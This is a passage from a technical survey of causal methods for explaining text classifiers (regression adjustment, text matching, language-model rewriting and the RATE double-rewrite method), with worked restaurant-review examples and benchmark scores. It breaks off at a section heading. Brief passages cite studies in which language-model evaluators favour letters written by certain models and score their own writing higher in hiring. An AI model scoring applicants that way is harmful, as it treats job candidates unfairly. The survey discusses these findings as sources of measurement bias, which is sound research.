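Methods that generate counterfactuals face a similar risk. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses a trained generator to change named attributes. If two attributes are correlated and only one is named, the generator may learn to change both, and the effect of both will be attributed to the named one.

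### Recovering missing attributes from an encoding

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to make up for missing labels with information from the text itself. They reduce the classifier's internal encoding of each text to a few numbers, then subtract what a linear regression predicts from the labels. A second regression predicts f's output from the labels and these remainders, which they call pseudo-concepts. To estimate an effect, they change a label, compute the second regression's new prediction and subtract f's output on the original text.

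The pseudo-concepts are constructed to be uncorrelated with the labels. In a least-squares regression, adding variables that are uncorrelated with the existing ones does not change the existing coefficients. The biased coefficient for service therefore stays at 0.50, and any correction has to come from another step.

The restaurant example shows where it could come from. Suppose that only service has a label and that the encoding contains only the verdict on the food. The table gives the estimated effect of improving the service in two reviews that complain about it. The true effect is 0.20 for both.

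| Calculation | Good food (f = 0.7) | Bad food (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| S-Learner, subtracting g's prediction for the old labels | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| S-Learner, subtracting f's actual output | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| MCCE, pseudo-concept held fixed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MCCE, pseudo-concept recomputed for the new label | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the last calculation removes the bias, and it gives the same result as an ordinary regression on the labels and the raw encoding. Gao and Chen's formula for new texts puts the changed labels into the subtraction, but as printed, it uses the labels of a single text where the training step uses those of the whole dataset. It is therefore unclear how closely their program matches the last row.

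MCCE was tested on CEBaB by hiding one or two of the four attributes from every method and averaging the results over all choices of hidden attributes. The error distances for BERT (lower is better) are below, first with one attribute hidden and then with two.

| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed review | 0.75 / 0.75 | 1.52 / 1.52 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| S-Learner | 0.60 / 0.64 | 1.10 / 1.29 | 0.72 / 0.78 |
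| Proxy model trained with human edits | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.98 / 1.01 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| MCCE | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.99 / 1.02 | 0.68 / 0.66 |

MCCE beats S-Learner throughout and roughly ties with the proxy model, which needs edited reviews for training. Hiding a second attribute worsens S-Learner's estimates but hardly affects MCCE's. Both comparisons make MCCE look somewhat better than it is. Gao and Chen's S-Learner subtracts f's actual output for the original review, as in the second row of the restaurant table, so any error in predicting that output becomes part of the estimated effect. Abraham and colleagues' version doesn't have this problem. The proxy model also does much worse here than in Wu and colleagues' test, where its cosine distance was 0.35. The L2 distances are also larger than in the original CEBaB results, so the scores are best compared only with each other.

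### The attribute alone, or with its usual company

Whether 0.50 is wrong depends on which effect is being estimated. In *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023) aim to estimate what they call the natural effect. This is the mean response to texts that have an attribute, along with everything that usually accompanies it, minus the mean response to texts that lack it. For example, optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and they argue that its effect without positive emotion would be hard to interpret. When the response is a classifier's output, the natural effect equals the naive difference, so the natural effect of service in the 80% / 20% collection is 0.50.

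Two years later, the same group studied the isolated effect, the effect of the attribute alone. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) defines it as the average effect of changing the attribute when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. For service, the isolated effect is 0.20. The paper's example is machine-written text whose factual errors tend to come with inflammatory language. Someone who wants to reduce the harm to readers has to know which of the two is responsible, but the natural effect of the errors includes the effects of both.

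An attribute's natural effect can also differ between collections of text, because the other attributes that tend to occur with it differ. In the 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues studied what makes readers judge a comment hateful. Among Reddit comments, internet slang, expressions of insight and mentions of family had no significant effect. They then reweighted the Reddit comments to resemble those on Gab, a site users sometimes move to after other platforms block them. After reweighting, all three attributes made comments seem significantly less hateful.

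The natural effect also differs from the total effect in the CV example. The total effect of gender includes only the differences in the CV that gender causes, while the natural effect includes anything that happens to be more common in men's CVs.

### Estimating the isolated effect

To isolate an attribute, the estimator has to hold the rest of the text fixed, and the rest of a text is far too varied to put into a regression in full. Lin and colleagues replace it with a summary s, such as a list of the word categories that occur in the text, or an embedding from a language model. They then fit two models. The first, g(a, s), predicts the response from the attribute a (1 or 0) and the summary. The second, p(s), predicts the probability that a text with summary s has the attribute. For n texts with responses Y, the estimate is

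effect = (1/n) Σ [ g(1, s) − g(0, s) + w × (Y − g(a, s)) ],

where w is 1/p(s) for texts with the attribute and −1/(1 − p(s)) for texts without it.

The difference g(1, s) − g(0, s) is S-Learner's estimate, with the summary in place of the other labels. The last term uses g's errors to correct it, giving more weight to texts whose attribute value is unlikely given the summary, such as a review that pans the food and praises the service. If either g or p is correct, the estimate is right on average. In the example with the interaction, an additive g alone gives an average of 0.15. The correction brings this to the true value of 0.20, but the estimates for individual reviews are still wrong.

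This protection does not help if the summary leaves out something important, because both models depend on it. Lin and colleagues therefore derive a limit on the resulting bias:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

The first two quantities come from the data. σ² is the mean squared error of g, called fidelity, and ν² is the mean of w², called overlap. Smaller is better for both. The other two depend on the omitted text. C_Y measures how much that text would improve the prediction of the response, and C_D measures how much it would change the weights. They play the same roles as β₂ and δ in the omitted-variable formula. The analyst can't calculate C_Y or C_D, so has to consider a range of plausible values.

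### Why better fidelity can worsen overlap

A more detailed summary predicts the response better, which lowers σ. But it also tends to reveal whether the text has the attribute, which pushes p(s) towards 0 or 1 and makes some of the weights very large. If the summary reveals nothing about the attribute and half the texts have it, ν² is 4. If every text's p(s) is either 0.8 or 0.2, ν² is 6.25, and if every p(s) is either 0.99 or 0.01, it is 101. The classifier's own encoding, which MCCE uses, is close to this extreme case, since it predicts f's output almost perfectly but is likely to reveal the verdict on the service as well.

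To weigh the two against each other, Lin and colleagues divide the size of the estimated effect by σ × ν. The result, which they call the robustness value, is the level of C_Y × C_D at which the omitted text could reverse the sign of the effect. With an effect of 0.2, a σ of 0.1 and a ν of 2.5, the robustness value is 0.8. A richer summary that halves σ to 0.05 but raises ν to 10 lowers the robustness value to 0.4, so the estimate is less robust even though g is more accurate.

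They observed this trade-off in an experiment on 5,000 Amazon reviews. They simulated the number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew each category's true effect. They then estimated the effect of one category at a time, using two to nine of the others as the summary. When the votes were a linear function of the categories, larger summaries generally brought the estimates closer to the truth and raised the robustness value. In a nonlinear version, the robustness value for internet slang stayed about the same up to six categories and then fell sharply, and the estimate began to move away from the true effect at the same point.

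A test on real data was less conclusive. Lin and colleagues used about 5,000 Reddit posts to estimate whether people were more likely to lose over 5% of their weight on tirzepatide than on semaglutide, and compared the estimates with a clinical trial's result. They tried eleven summaries, and every 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. Still, compressing two of the embeddings to 200 numbers each moved the estimates based on them from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it.

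*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) deals with the trade-off by removing information about the attribute from the embedding before adjusting for the embedding. The paper reports marked improvements in simulations with a known true effect. The method is for experiments in which a language model writes texts with more or less of an attribute, and the adjustment is meant to account for the side effects of that change. In an existing collection of reviews, removing this information could backfire. Subtracting everything in the embedding that service predicts also removes the part of the food verdict that is correlated with service, and a linear regression on the remainder would return 0.50 again, as in MCCE.

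### When the reader is a classifier

Lin and colleagues developed these methods for human readers, and applying them to a classifier is easier in some ways. Something outside the text, such as a reader's politics, may influence both what they read and how they respond. Researchers rule this out by assigning texts to readers at random. A classifier's prediction depends only on the text, so the problem doesn't arise. Anyone with access to f can also run it on comments from Gab, instead of reweighting Reddit comments to learn about Gab.

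If f always gives the same text the same score, all of g's error comes from what the summary leaves out. C_Y is therefore 1, its highest possible value, and the analyst has to make assumptions only about C_D.

The numerical summary of the text remains the weak point. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) applies the same kind of limit to a different problem, how well a language model will perform on a new kind of text. It distinguishes facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, from details that are in the text but missing from the summary. Only the missing details can bias an estimate of f's behaviour, since f can't respond to anything outside the text. But f may respond to details that no human reader would notice, so a summary adequate for predicting people's reactions may be inadequate for f.

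### Who supplies the causal graph

With all these estimators, the analyst has to decide which attributes to hold fixed, and the right choice depends on the causal graph. Researchers often assume a graph with no arrows between the attributes, meaning that each attribute can change without affecting the others. Abraham and colleagues assumed this for CEBaB, and *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of whether language models' explanations of their answers are faithful, does the same. This assumption would be wrong for gender and work experience. Toker and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by specifying the graph themselves and generating the texts from it, which is possible only for a benchmark.

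According to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, the graph for existing texts usually comes from a mixture of data and expert knowledge. An expert can delete an arrow that makes no sense. However, the more the graph is based on data, the more likely it is to contain the spurious correlations that the analyst wanted to remove.

### A graph of what the model perceives

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) learns a graph of how a language model gets from the text to the attributes it infers, and from those to its prediction. The graphs above instead describe how attributes lead to a text and the text to a prediction. An analyst therefore can't use the learned graph to determine whether experience mediates the effect of gender on a CV, but it may show which attributes the model relies on.

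The method has four phases, and the model under study does most of the work:

1. The model classifies every text, and its predictions replace the true labels.
2. It looks at small batches of texts from different classes and proposes attributes that tell the classes apart. For each text, it then states which classes each attribute supports. A headache, for example, might support both migraine and sinusitis.
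3. It rewrites each text in a chain of 11 rounds, each time strengthening or weakening the link between one attribute and one class. A rewrite counts only if the intended change took place and no more than one or two other attributes changed. This produces combinations of attributes that are rare in the original texts.
4. An algorithm for causal discovery, which infers arrows from patterns of statistical dependence, builds the graph.

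Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to three models and three tasks: diagnosing one of three diseases from LIBERTy's synthetic patient descriptions, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and choosing the better of two answers to a question from Reddit. In the diagnosis task, the models produced similar attributes, which matched the symptoms in LIBERTy's graph, but the arrows between them differed from model to model. In the other two tasks, the attributes differed as well.

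Since nobody knows the true graph, the researchers tested whether the parents of an attribute or prediction (its direct causes in the graph) predict it better than other sets of attributes do. The table shows how accurately a logistic regression predicts each model's answers from the parents, and its average accuracy with sets that lack at least one parent.

| Model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Choosing answers |
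|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 67% / 61% | 80% / 77% | 79% / 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% / 59% | 84% / 78% | 83% / 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% / 56% | 80% / 75% | 64% / 62% |

The parents do better than the average set in every case, but the average is easy to beat because it includes very small sets. The parents are among the three best sets in every diagnosis test for Gemini and gpt-oss, but in only half of the tests for Qwen. The test also measures only prediction, and an attribute can predict an answer well without causing it.

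The method also assumes that the text influences the prediction only through the attributes it has found, but the accuracies make this doubtful. The models classified the texts at temperature zero, which is meant to make their answers repeatable, so a complete set of causes should predict the answers almost perfectly. In the diagnosis task, the parents predict about two thirds of them. The additive regression and errors in labelling the attributes may explain some of the shortfall, but attributes that the model uses and the method missed would also lower the accuracy.

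Another weakness of the labels is that the model, when reporting which classes each attribute supports, may adjust its reports to fit the answer it has already chosen. The prediction would then influence the attribute, but the method allows only arrows that point towards the prediction. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's judgments of its own labels and rewrites can be unfaithful, and suggest checking them with human audits or other models.

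## Matching each text with a similar one

Matching substitutes a similar real text for the missing counterfactual. It keeps whole texts, whereas regression replaces each text with its labels or a summary. The borrowed-review baseline on CEBaB is a simple example. For a review x that complains about the service, the match m(x) is a real review that praises the service and is otherwise similar to x, and the estimated effect is f(m(x)) − f(x).

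The idea comes from social science, where the text was usually the confounder and the treatment was something outside the text. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, paired censored posts by Chinese social media users with similar uncensored posts, and found that censored users were more likely to be censored again. Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018), in *Matching with Text Data*, described text matching as a choice of how to turn texts into numbers and a choice of how to measure the distance between them. They had people judge the matches produced by more than 100 combinations of these choices.

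Matching is harder when explaining a classifier, because the attribute is part of the text. A good similarity measure has to ignore the opinion expressed about the service and account for everything else.

### What counts as alike

One option is to match on the propensity score, the probability that a text has the attribute given the confounders. In the 80% / 20% restaurant example, with equal numbers of good-service and bad-service reviews, the score is 0.8 for reviews that praise the food and 0.2 for those that criticize it. Matching on the score therefore matches on the food, which is the confounder in this example.

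In practice, the score is unknown, and a model has to estimate it from the text. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) warns that matching on such an estimate is biased in general, because the method needs the true score. The problem is worse for a classifier's attributes, since the model can tell from the text whether a review praises the service or complains about it. It gives complaints a score near 0 and praise a score near 1, so the "good service" review with the score closest to a complaint's is probably one whose praise the model missed or detected only weakly.

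Even the true propensity score would be better for estimating average effects than individual ones. Texts with equal scores have similar confounders on average, but any two of them can be very different. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a post about a protest and a pornographic post that are equally likely to be censored.

Matching on labels, as the borrowed-review baseline does, avoids such pairs. The match agrees with the missing text on every labeled attribute, but the method ignores everything else.

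A third approach is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The analyst chooses the good-service review whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the original's. This needs no labels for food or ambiance, but off-the-shelf embeddings aren't designed to capture only the similarities that matter for this comparison. The method may match a review that praises the lobster with one that complains about it. The embeddings also reflect service, so the method may favour reviews that praise the waiter only faintly, which would make the effect look too small.

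### An embedding trained for one attribute

Gat and colleagues train a separate embedding for each attribute, using four sets of texts for every training review. The table shows their lobster example, where the change of interest is from bad to good service.

| Set | Example | Where the texts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | ChatGPT changes the service and keeps the rest |
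| Valid matches | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | real reviews with the same food, ambiance and noise labels |
| Wrongly edited texts | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | ChatGPT changes another attribute, here the ambiance |
| Invalid matches | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | real reviews with other labels |

Small classifiers trained on labelled reviews predict the labels used to sort real reviews into valid and invalid matches. Gat and colleagues also use these classifiers to check ChatGPT's counterfactuals, and discard any in which another attribute seems to have changed.

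Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the original towards one text and pushes it away from another. Let s₊ be the original's cosine similarity to the text that should be closer, and s₋ its similarity to the text that should be farther away. For one such pair, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ],

where τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. If s₊ is 0.8 and s₋ is 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If the two similarities are swapped, it is 2.13, and training adjusts the embedding to reduce it.

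At each step, Gat and colleagues draw one text from each of the four sets. The total loss has one term for each of the six possible pairs. Together, the terms train the embedding to rank the four texts by similarity to the original in a fixed order: the counterfactual first, then the valid match, the wrongly edited text and the invalid match.

The comparisons with edited texts determine what the embedding learns to ignore. The friendly-waiter version should be close to the original even though the service has changed. The version without the decor should be farther away, even though it shares most of its words with the original. This version still ranks above the invalid match because it may share the original's style and syntax.

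Only training requires ChatGPT. In Gat and colleagues' test, finding matches for 100 reviews after training took 0.27 seconds, while having ChatGPT rewrite them took about four minutes. The embedding doesn't depend on f, so an auditor can use the same matches to compare several classifiers.

### Scores on CEBaB

Gat and colleagues compared these methods on all 24 attribute changes in CEBaB, six for each of the four attributes. The five classifiers they explained were DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned to predict star ratings, and two sizes of the chat model Llama 2, used without fine-tuning. The pool of possible matches was half of the exclusive training set, or about 730 reviews. The table gives the error distance (lower is better) averaged over the changes, the classifiers and the three distance measures.

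| How the match is chosen | One match | Ten matches |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Same labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Off-the-shelf embedding (either of two) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Embedding trained to predict star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Learned embedding | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Every method, including the random one, chooses only among reviews with the new value of the studied attribute. The learned embedding has the lowest error in both columns, and with one match it also has the lowest average error for each of the five classifiers. Rewriting by a language model had even lower errors, about 0.3. Matching on the propensity score is worse than choosing at random, as expected if it favours reviews with doubtful labels.

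With one match, the embedding trained on star ratings is worse than random matching at finding the direction of an effect (average cosine distance 0.73, compared with 0.60). Reviews with similar ratings are close together in this embedding, so matching tends to pair a bad-service review with a good-service review that has about the same rating. The difference in f's output is then often small, and its sign depends on whatever else differs between the two reviews. Yet Toker and colleagues got their best results on synthetic texts with an embedding of this kind, though they did not test Gat and colleagues' learned embedding.

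### Why several matches help, up to a point

With k matches, the analyst averages f's output over all of them, then subtracts f's output on the original. Averaging ten matches lowered the error of every method in the table. Ten random matches even gave a lower error (0.54) than a single match with the right labels (0.58).

The error of a single match has two parts, noise and bias. The noise comes from incidental differences between reviews, such as longer sentences or a mention of waiting for a table, that affect f's prediction. If these differences are unrelated from one match to the next, averaging ten matches cuts the noise to about a third. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, which is the amount by which the matches differ from the counterfactual text on average. Ten random matches score well on CEBaB, which suggests that much of a single match's error there is noise.

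The bias grows as the estimate uses more matches from the ranked list. Suppose the pool contains 100 good-service reviews in the 80% / 20% example, so 80 praise the food and 20 pan it. For a review that pans both food and service, f gives 0.2, and the true effect of better service is 0.20. A perfect ranking puts the 20 valid matches first, and they give exactly 0.20. With 40 matches, half of them praise the food, and the estimate rises to 0.45. With all 100, it is 0.60, and matching no longer corrects for the food. A review that praises the food has 80 valid matches, so with a perfect ranking its estimate stays correct for up to 80 matches.

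Gat and colleagues observed the same pattern when they plotted the L2 distance for DistilBERT. With the learned embedding, the error fell until about 20 matches, then rose, and by about 100 it was as high as with a single match. With the other methods, the error rose more slowly after its minimum, because those methods rank the reviews less well and their later matches are not much worse than their early ones. Gat and colleagues used ten matches throughout but suggest choosing the number separately for each text, which would suit the restaurant example.

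Another option is to give better matches more weight. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes TextMatch, a method for matching papers. It weights each match by its similarity score divided by the sum of all the scores. This helps only if the scores differ a lot. If the 20 valid matches in the example have a similarity of 0.9 and the other 80 have 0.6, weighting lowers the estimate only from 0.60 to 0.56.

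Averaging can also worsen the norm difference, which the combined score does not show. For BERT, using ten matches instead of one improved the learned embedding's cosine distance from 0.55 to 0.46 and its L2 distance from 0.70 to 0.63, but the norm difference rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41. This is probably because averaging smooths out large changes in f's output, which makes the estimated effects too small. It is also debatable whether an average over ten other people's reviews still describes the effect on one particular review.

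### Putting the true counterfactual in the pool

A match can be poor because the search missed a better text or because the pool didn't contain one. To distinguish these causes, Gat and colleagues added CEBaB's human-written counterfactuals to the pool, and the learned embedding's error with one match fell from 0.52 to 0.09.

Choosing the true counterfactual gives an error of zero, because the benchmark uses the same text to compute the reference effect. If the other choices were about as bad as ordinary matches, an error of 0.09 means the search found the right text about five times in six. The embedding was the same in both runs, so most of the original error came from the candidate pool.

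But this is an easy test of the search, because a human edit often shares most of its wording with the original. Recognising such an edit is easier than deciding which of two reviews by other people is the better substitute. Gat and colleagues' ablations, in which they retrained the embedding without some of the four sets, show the difference. The table gives the error with one match, averaged over the three distances, for three pools. The last pool adds wrongly edited texts to the real reviews.

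| Training texts | Real reviews only | With true counterfactuals | With wrongly edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| No counterfactuals | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| No valid matches | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| No wrongly edited texts | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| No invalid matches | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Real reviews only | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The embedding trained without wrongly edited texts is best at finding the true counterfactual, but it does worst when the pool contains wrongly edited texts. Apparently, any text that closely resembles the original scores highly under this embedding, whether or not the right attribute has changed. A low error when the pool contains the true counterfactual is therefore not enough to show that an embedding has learned which differences matter.

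When the pool contains only real reviews, as it would for an auditor, all the versions perform about equally well. Even the embedding trained without machine-edited texts has an error of 0.52, compared with 0.59 for the off-the-shelf embeddings. Most of the benefit on CEBaB therefore seems to come from training on the labels, with the edited texts adding little. The labels didn't have to come from humans, since the error was 0.51 when ChatGPT supplied them.

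### Where matching fails

The most basic way matching can fail is that the pool contains no valid match. Of the CEBaB texts with a noise label, about 14% are labeled positive. At that rate, a pool of 730 reviews has about 100 candidates for a change to positive noise. These are spread across the 27 possible combinations of labels for the other three attributes, so each combination has about four candidates on average, and some will have none. As Mozer and colleagues note, good matches become even scarcer when the text is represented in more detail.

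Analysts can leave out texts that have no match, but the estimate then applies only to the texts that remain. In the earlier example, good service adds 0.1 to the classifier's prediction when the food is good and 0.3 when it is bad, with an average effect of 0.2. If the pool has no reviews with good service and bad food, leaving out the unmatched reviews gives 0.1, which is correct only for restaurants with good food. Gat and colleagues' version of label matching gives no estimate when it finds no valid match, while Toker and colleagues' version then accepts a review with one label that doesn't match. An embedding always returns the nearest text, however far away it is, so the analyst has to check whether that text is similar enough.

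Gat and colleagues tested a severe case in which each tweet could be matched only with tweets on other subjects. The tweets covered five subjects, including abortion and climate change. GPT-4 had rewritten many of them to suggest that the writer was, for example, a teenager or a farmer, and it also wrote the reference counterfactuals. Gat and colleagues estimated how the writer's apparent age, gender and job affected two classifiers that predict whether a tweet supports or opposes its subject. The learned embedding was still the best matching method overall, but it was hardly better than chance at finding the direction of the effects. With one match, its cosine distances for the two classifiers were 0.84 and 0.74, compared with 0.85 and 0.77 for random matches.

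Wrong labels can make an invalid match look valid. In Abraham and colleagues' tests, a RoBERTa labeller had a macro-F1 of 0.88. If each predicted label were right 88% of the time and the errors were independent, the labels for the three attributes held fixed would all be right for only 68% of reviews. In the restaurant example, a wrong food label changes the estimated effect of service by 0.5, more than twice the true effect. If the service label is wrong, the "good service" match may contain another complaint about the service, and the estimate then leaves out the effect of service.

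Unlabelled attributes, such as prices, bias matching on labels in the same way that they bias a regression. An embedding may capture prices without a label, but the learned embedding is trained on examples that treat prices inconsistently. Its counterfactuals keep a complaint about prices, while its valid matches can differ on prices because they only have to agree on the labelled attributes.

Roberts and colleagues recommend reading the matched texts side by side, which can reveal differences that the labels or the embedding don't capture. An auditor can do the same with reviews, but won't see differences that only f responds to.

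Differences in style remain even when all the labels are right. The pizza review is a valid match for the lobster review, but it is by a different author, who writes "great" instead of "excellent". If f has learned to give long reviews lower scores and the match is longer than the original, the estimate includes the effect of the extra length. In Gat and colleagues' causal graph, style and length are independent of the four attributes, so these errors cancel out over many pairs and don't bias the average effect. They can still distort the estimate when the pool is small. Style does matter for the individual effect, which by definition holds the author's style fixed.

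The independence assumption may also be wrong. A diner who is hard to please may complain about the waiter and use harsher words throughout the review. The diner's temperament is then a confounder. If it affects f through wording that the labels do not cover, averaging over more matches will not remove the bias.

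## Having a language model rewrite the text

When no existing review is close enough to the counterfactual, a language model can write the missing review. For example, it can make the waiter friendly while keeping the comments on the lobster and the decor and most of the author's wording. The estimate then depends on how well the model rewrites instead of on which other reviews exist.

### From the causal graph to the prompt

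Gat and colleagues derive the prompt from the causal graph. Their procedure comes down to five steps:

1. Choose the attribute to change and its new value, such as service from negative to positive.
2. Find the attributes to hold fixed. Together they must block every path between the studied attribute and f's output that starts with an arrow into the studied attribute, and the studied attribute must not influence any of them. Statisticians call this the back-door criterion.
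3. Ask the language model for the change, and name the attributes it must keep, adding the mediators only for a direct effect.
4. Run f on the original and on the rewrite.
5. Subtract the output for the original from the output for the rewrite. With several rewrites, average the differences.

For service in CEBaB, the list from step 2 is food, ambiance and noise. The list excludes the star rating because it is a collider. If the model were told to keep the review at three stars, it would be pushed to describe the food as worse whenever it described the service as better.

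The procedure requires the causal graph and a language model that follows the prompt. It works with few or no labelled texts, and without a pool of candidates or access to f's weights.

### Scores on CEBaB

In 2023, Gat and colleagues tested three rewriters on the same attribute changes and classifiers they used to test their matching methods. Two of the rewriters were ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, with different prompts. One prompt contained only the instruction (zero-shot), and the other also included three human edits as examples (few-shot). The third rewriter was T5, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on the human edits in CEBaB's inclusive training set. The table gives the error distance, averaged as before.

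| Rewriter | One rewrite | Ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.32 | 0.29 |

All three did far better than the best matching method, which had an error of 0.52 with one match. However, rewriting later did poorly on LIBERTy's synthetic texts.

Training on human edits can explain the small model's lead. The estimate is f(rewrite) − f(original) and the reference is f(human edit) − f(original), so the gap between them is f(rewrite) − f(human edit). A rewriter therefore scores well by writing what a CEBaB worker would have written. T5 could learn the workers' habits from the training edits, as Wu and colleagues' proxy model could, while ChatGPT had only the three examples in its few-shot prompt. This makes the lead of 0.02 weak evidence that T5 comes closer to what the diner would have written.

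Rewriting did less well on the tweets in which GPT-4 had changed the writer's apparent age, gender or job. With one rewrite, ChatGPT's cosine distances for the two classifiers were 0.74 and 0.65, compared with 0.84 and 0.74 for the best matching method. Both of ChatGPT's distances are closer to that of a random guess (1) than to a perfect score (0), even though a related model had written the reference texts. The classifier with the higher distance responds only weakly to the writer's profile. When the true effect is close to zero, incidental differences in wording can determine its sign.

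### How a rewrite goes wrong

Suppose the original review is "pasta was ok, waiter ignored us tbh", and the task is to make the service good.

The model may also change other attributes, as in "The pasta was superb, our waiter was charming and the room felt cosy." The measured effect then includes the effects of describing the food and the room more favourably.

A rewrite meant to change the service described in a restaurant review may change it only partly, as in "pasta was ok, waiter was nice but we waited 40 minutes tbh". This makes the estimated effect too small. *Walk the Talk?*, which estimates effects question by question, describes a similar problem with removing an attribute. If a rewrite deletes a patient's race but keeps the name, the model under study may infer the race from the name. Replacing one race with another is less risky, because the model can use the stated race instead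 of inferring it.

Or the model may add its own style: "The pasta was satisfactory, and our waiter was attentive throughout the meal." The only change in substance is to the service, but the spelling, sentence structure and tone are also different, and all of these may affect f's prediction.

Checking the rewrite's labels would catch a change to a labeled attribute, such as the superb pasta, but not the new tone. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several language-model judges, accounts for rewrites that pass its checks but still contain unintended changes. Its bound on the resulting error grows with the size of those changes relative to the intended signal. An unintended change that hardly matters when the attribute has a large effect can therefore obscure a small effect.

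Evidence from hiring suggests that writing style can considerably affect a model's scores. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above the evaluators' average for the same candidate, and Llama-3.1-8B's scored 0.53 points below it. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any model's letters fell to 0.12 points. Pagan and colleagues trace the preferences to measurable features such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement.

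A language model may also score its own writing more highly than other text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) presents evidence of this for résumés. An auditor who has a model rewrite résumés to change the applicant's gender, and then has the same model score them, could mistake this bias for an effect of gender. The study compares whole documents, so the bias from a light edit is probably smaller.

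Feldman and colleagues adjust features inside the model that writes the text instead of giving it instructions, and still find substantial bias in simple comparisons.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reduces the bias from the rewriter's style by comparing two rewrites with each other. The method is designed for reward models, which developers use to score the quality of a language model's responses during training. A reward model returns a single number instead of a class, but the same arithmetic works for a classifier's probability.

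1. Have the language model rewrite the text so that the attribute takes its other value.
2. Have it rewrite the result so that the attribute returns to its original value.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
4. Average the differences over all texts.

The subtraction uses the scores of the two rewritten versions and leaves out the original's score. If the model corrects typos whenever it rewrites, both versions are free of typos, so the correction cancels out.

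Suppose typos lower the restaurant classifier's output by 0.1 and the rewriter always fixes them. The true effect of service is 0.20. The table shows two reviews that praise the food.

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from original and first rewrite | Effect from both rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad service, typos | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Good service, typos | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

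Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 0.30 for one review and 0.10 for the other, but the correct effect is 0.20 for both. These errors cancel in an average over equal numbers of both kinds of review. If only the bad-service reviews have typos, however, they still give 0.30 while the good-service reviews give 0.20, so the average is 0.25. A single rewrite can therefore bring back the bias of the naive difference.

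### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. Write w for the attribute, z for everything the rewriter leaves alone, and ξ for the side features it may change, such as spelling. The first assumption is that after a rewrite, ξ follows the same distribution whichever way the attribute changed. The second is that the score splits into two parts that add up:

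score = a(w, z) + b(ξ).

The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

a(1, z) + E[b(ξ)] − a(0, z) − E[b(ξ)] = a(1, z) − a(0, z),

which is the effect of the attribute alone.

The first assumption determines which errors the method can remove. If the rewriter fixes typos in both directions, the effect of those fixes cancels. But if it makes the room cosy whenever it improves the service, and gloomy again whenever it worsens the service, the two rewrites also differ in ambiance, and the method attributes the combined effect to service. Errors from partial changes don't cancel either. If the version with the nice waiter still mentions a 40-minute wait, the estimate is too low.

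The second rewrite must also preserve, on average, the style the first one produced. If it polishes the text further and adds another 0.04, the estimates in the table become 0.16 and 0.24. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a study of language models that review scientific papers, avoids this problem by having a model rewrite each manuscript in two opposite directions and comparing the results, so that each version has gone through the model once. This might work less well with restaurant reviews. If a review already describes bad service, a model asked to make the service bad has little to change and may leave the typos in.

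The additive formula only approximates a classifier's probability, because the probability can't exceed 1. Correcting typos might raise it by 0.10 for a middling review but only 0.01 for a glowing one. If the two rewrites have exactly the same style, the difference in their probabilities is still a valid effect of service for a review in the language model's prose, but the effect may be different in the diner's own prose. Using log-odds instead of probabilities could reduce this problem, though it wouldn't remove every interaction.

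### How the double rewrite performed

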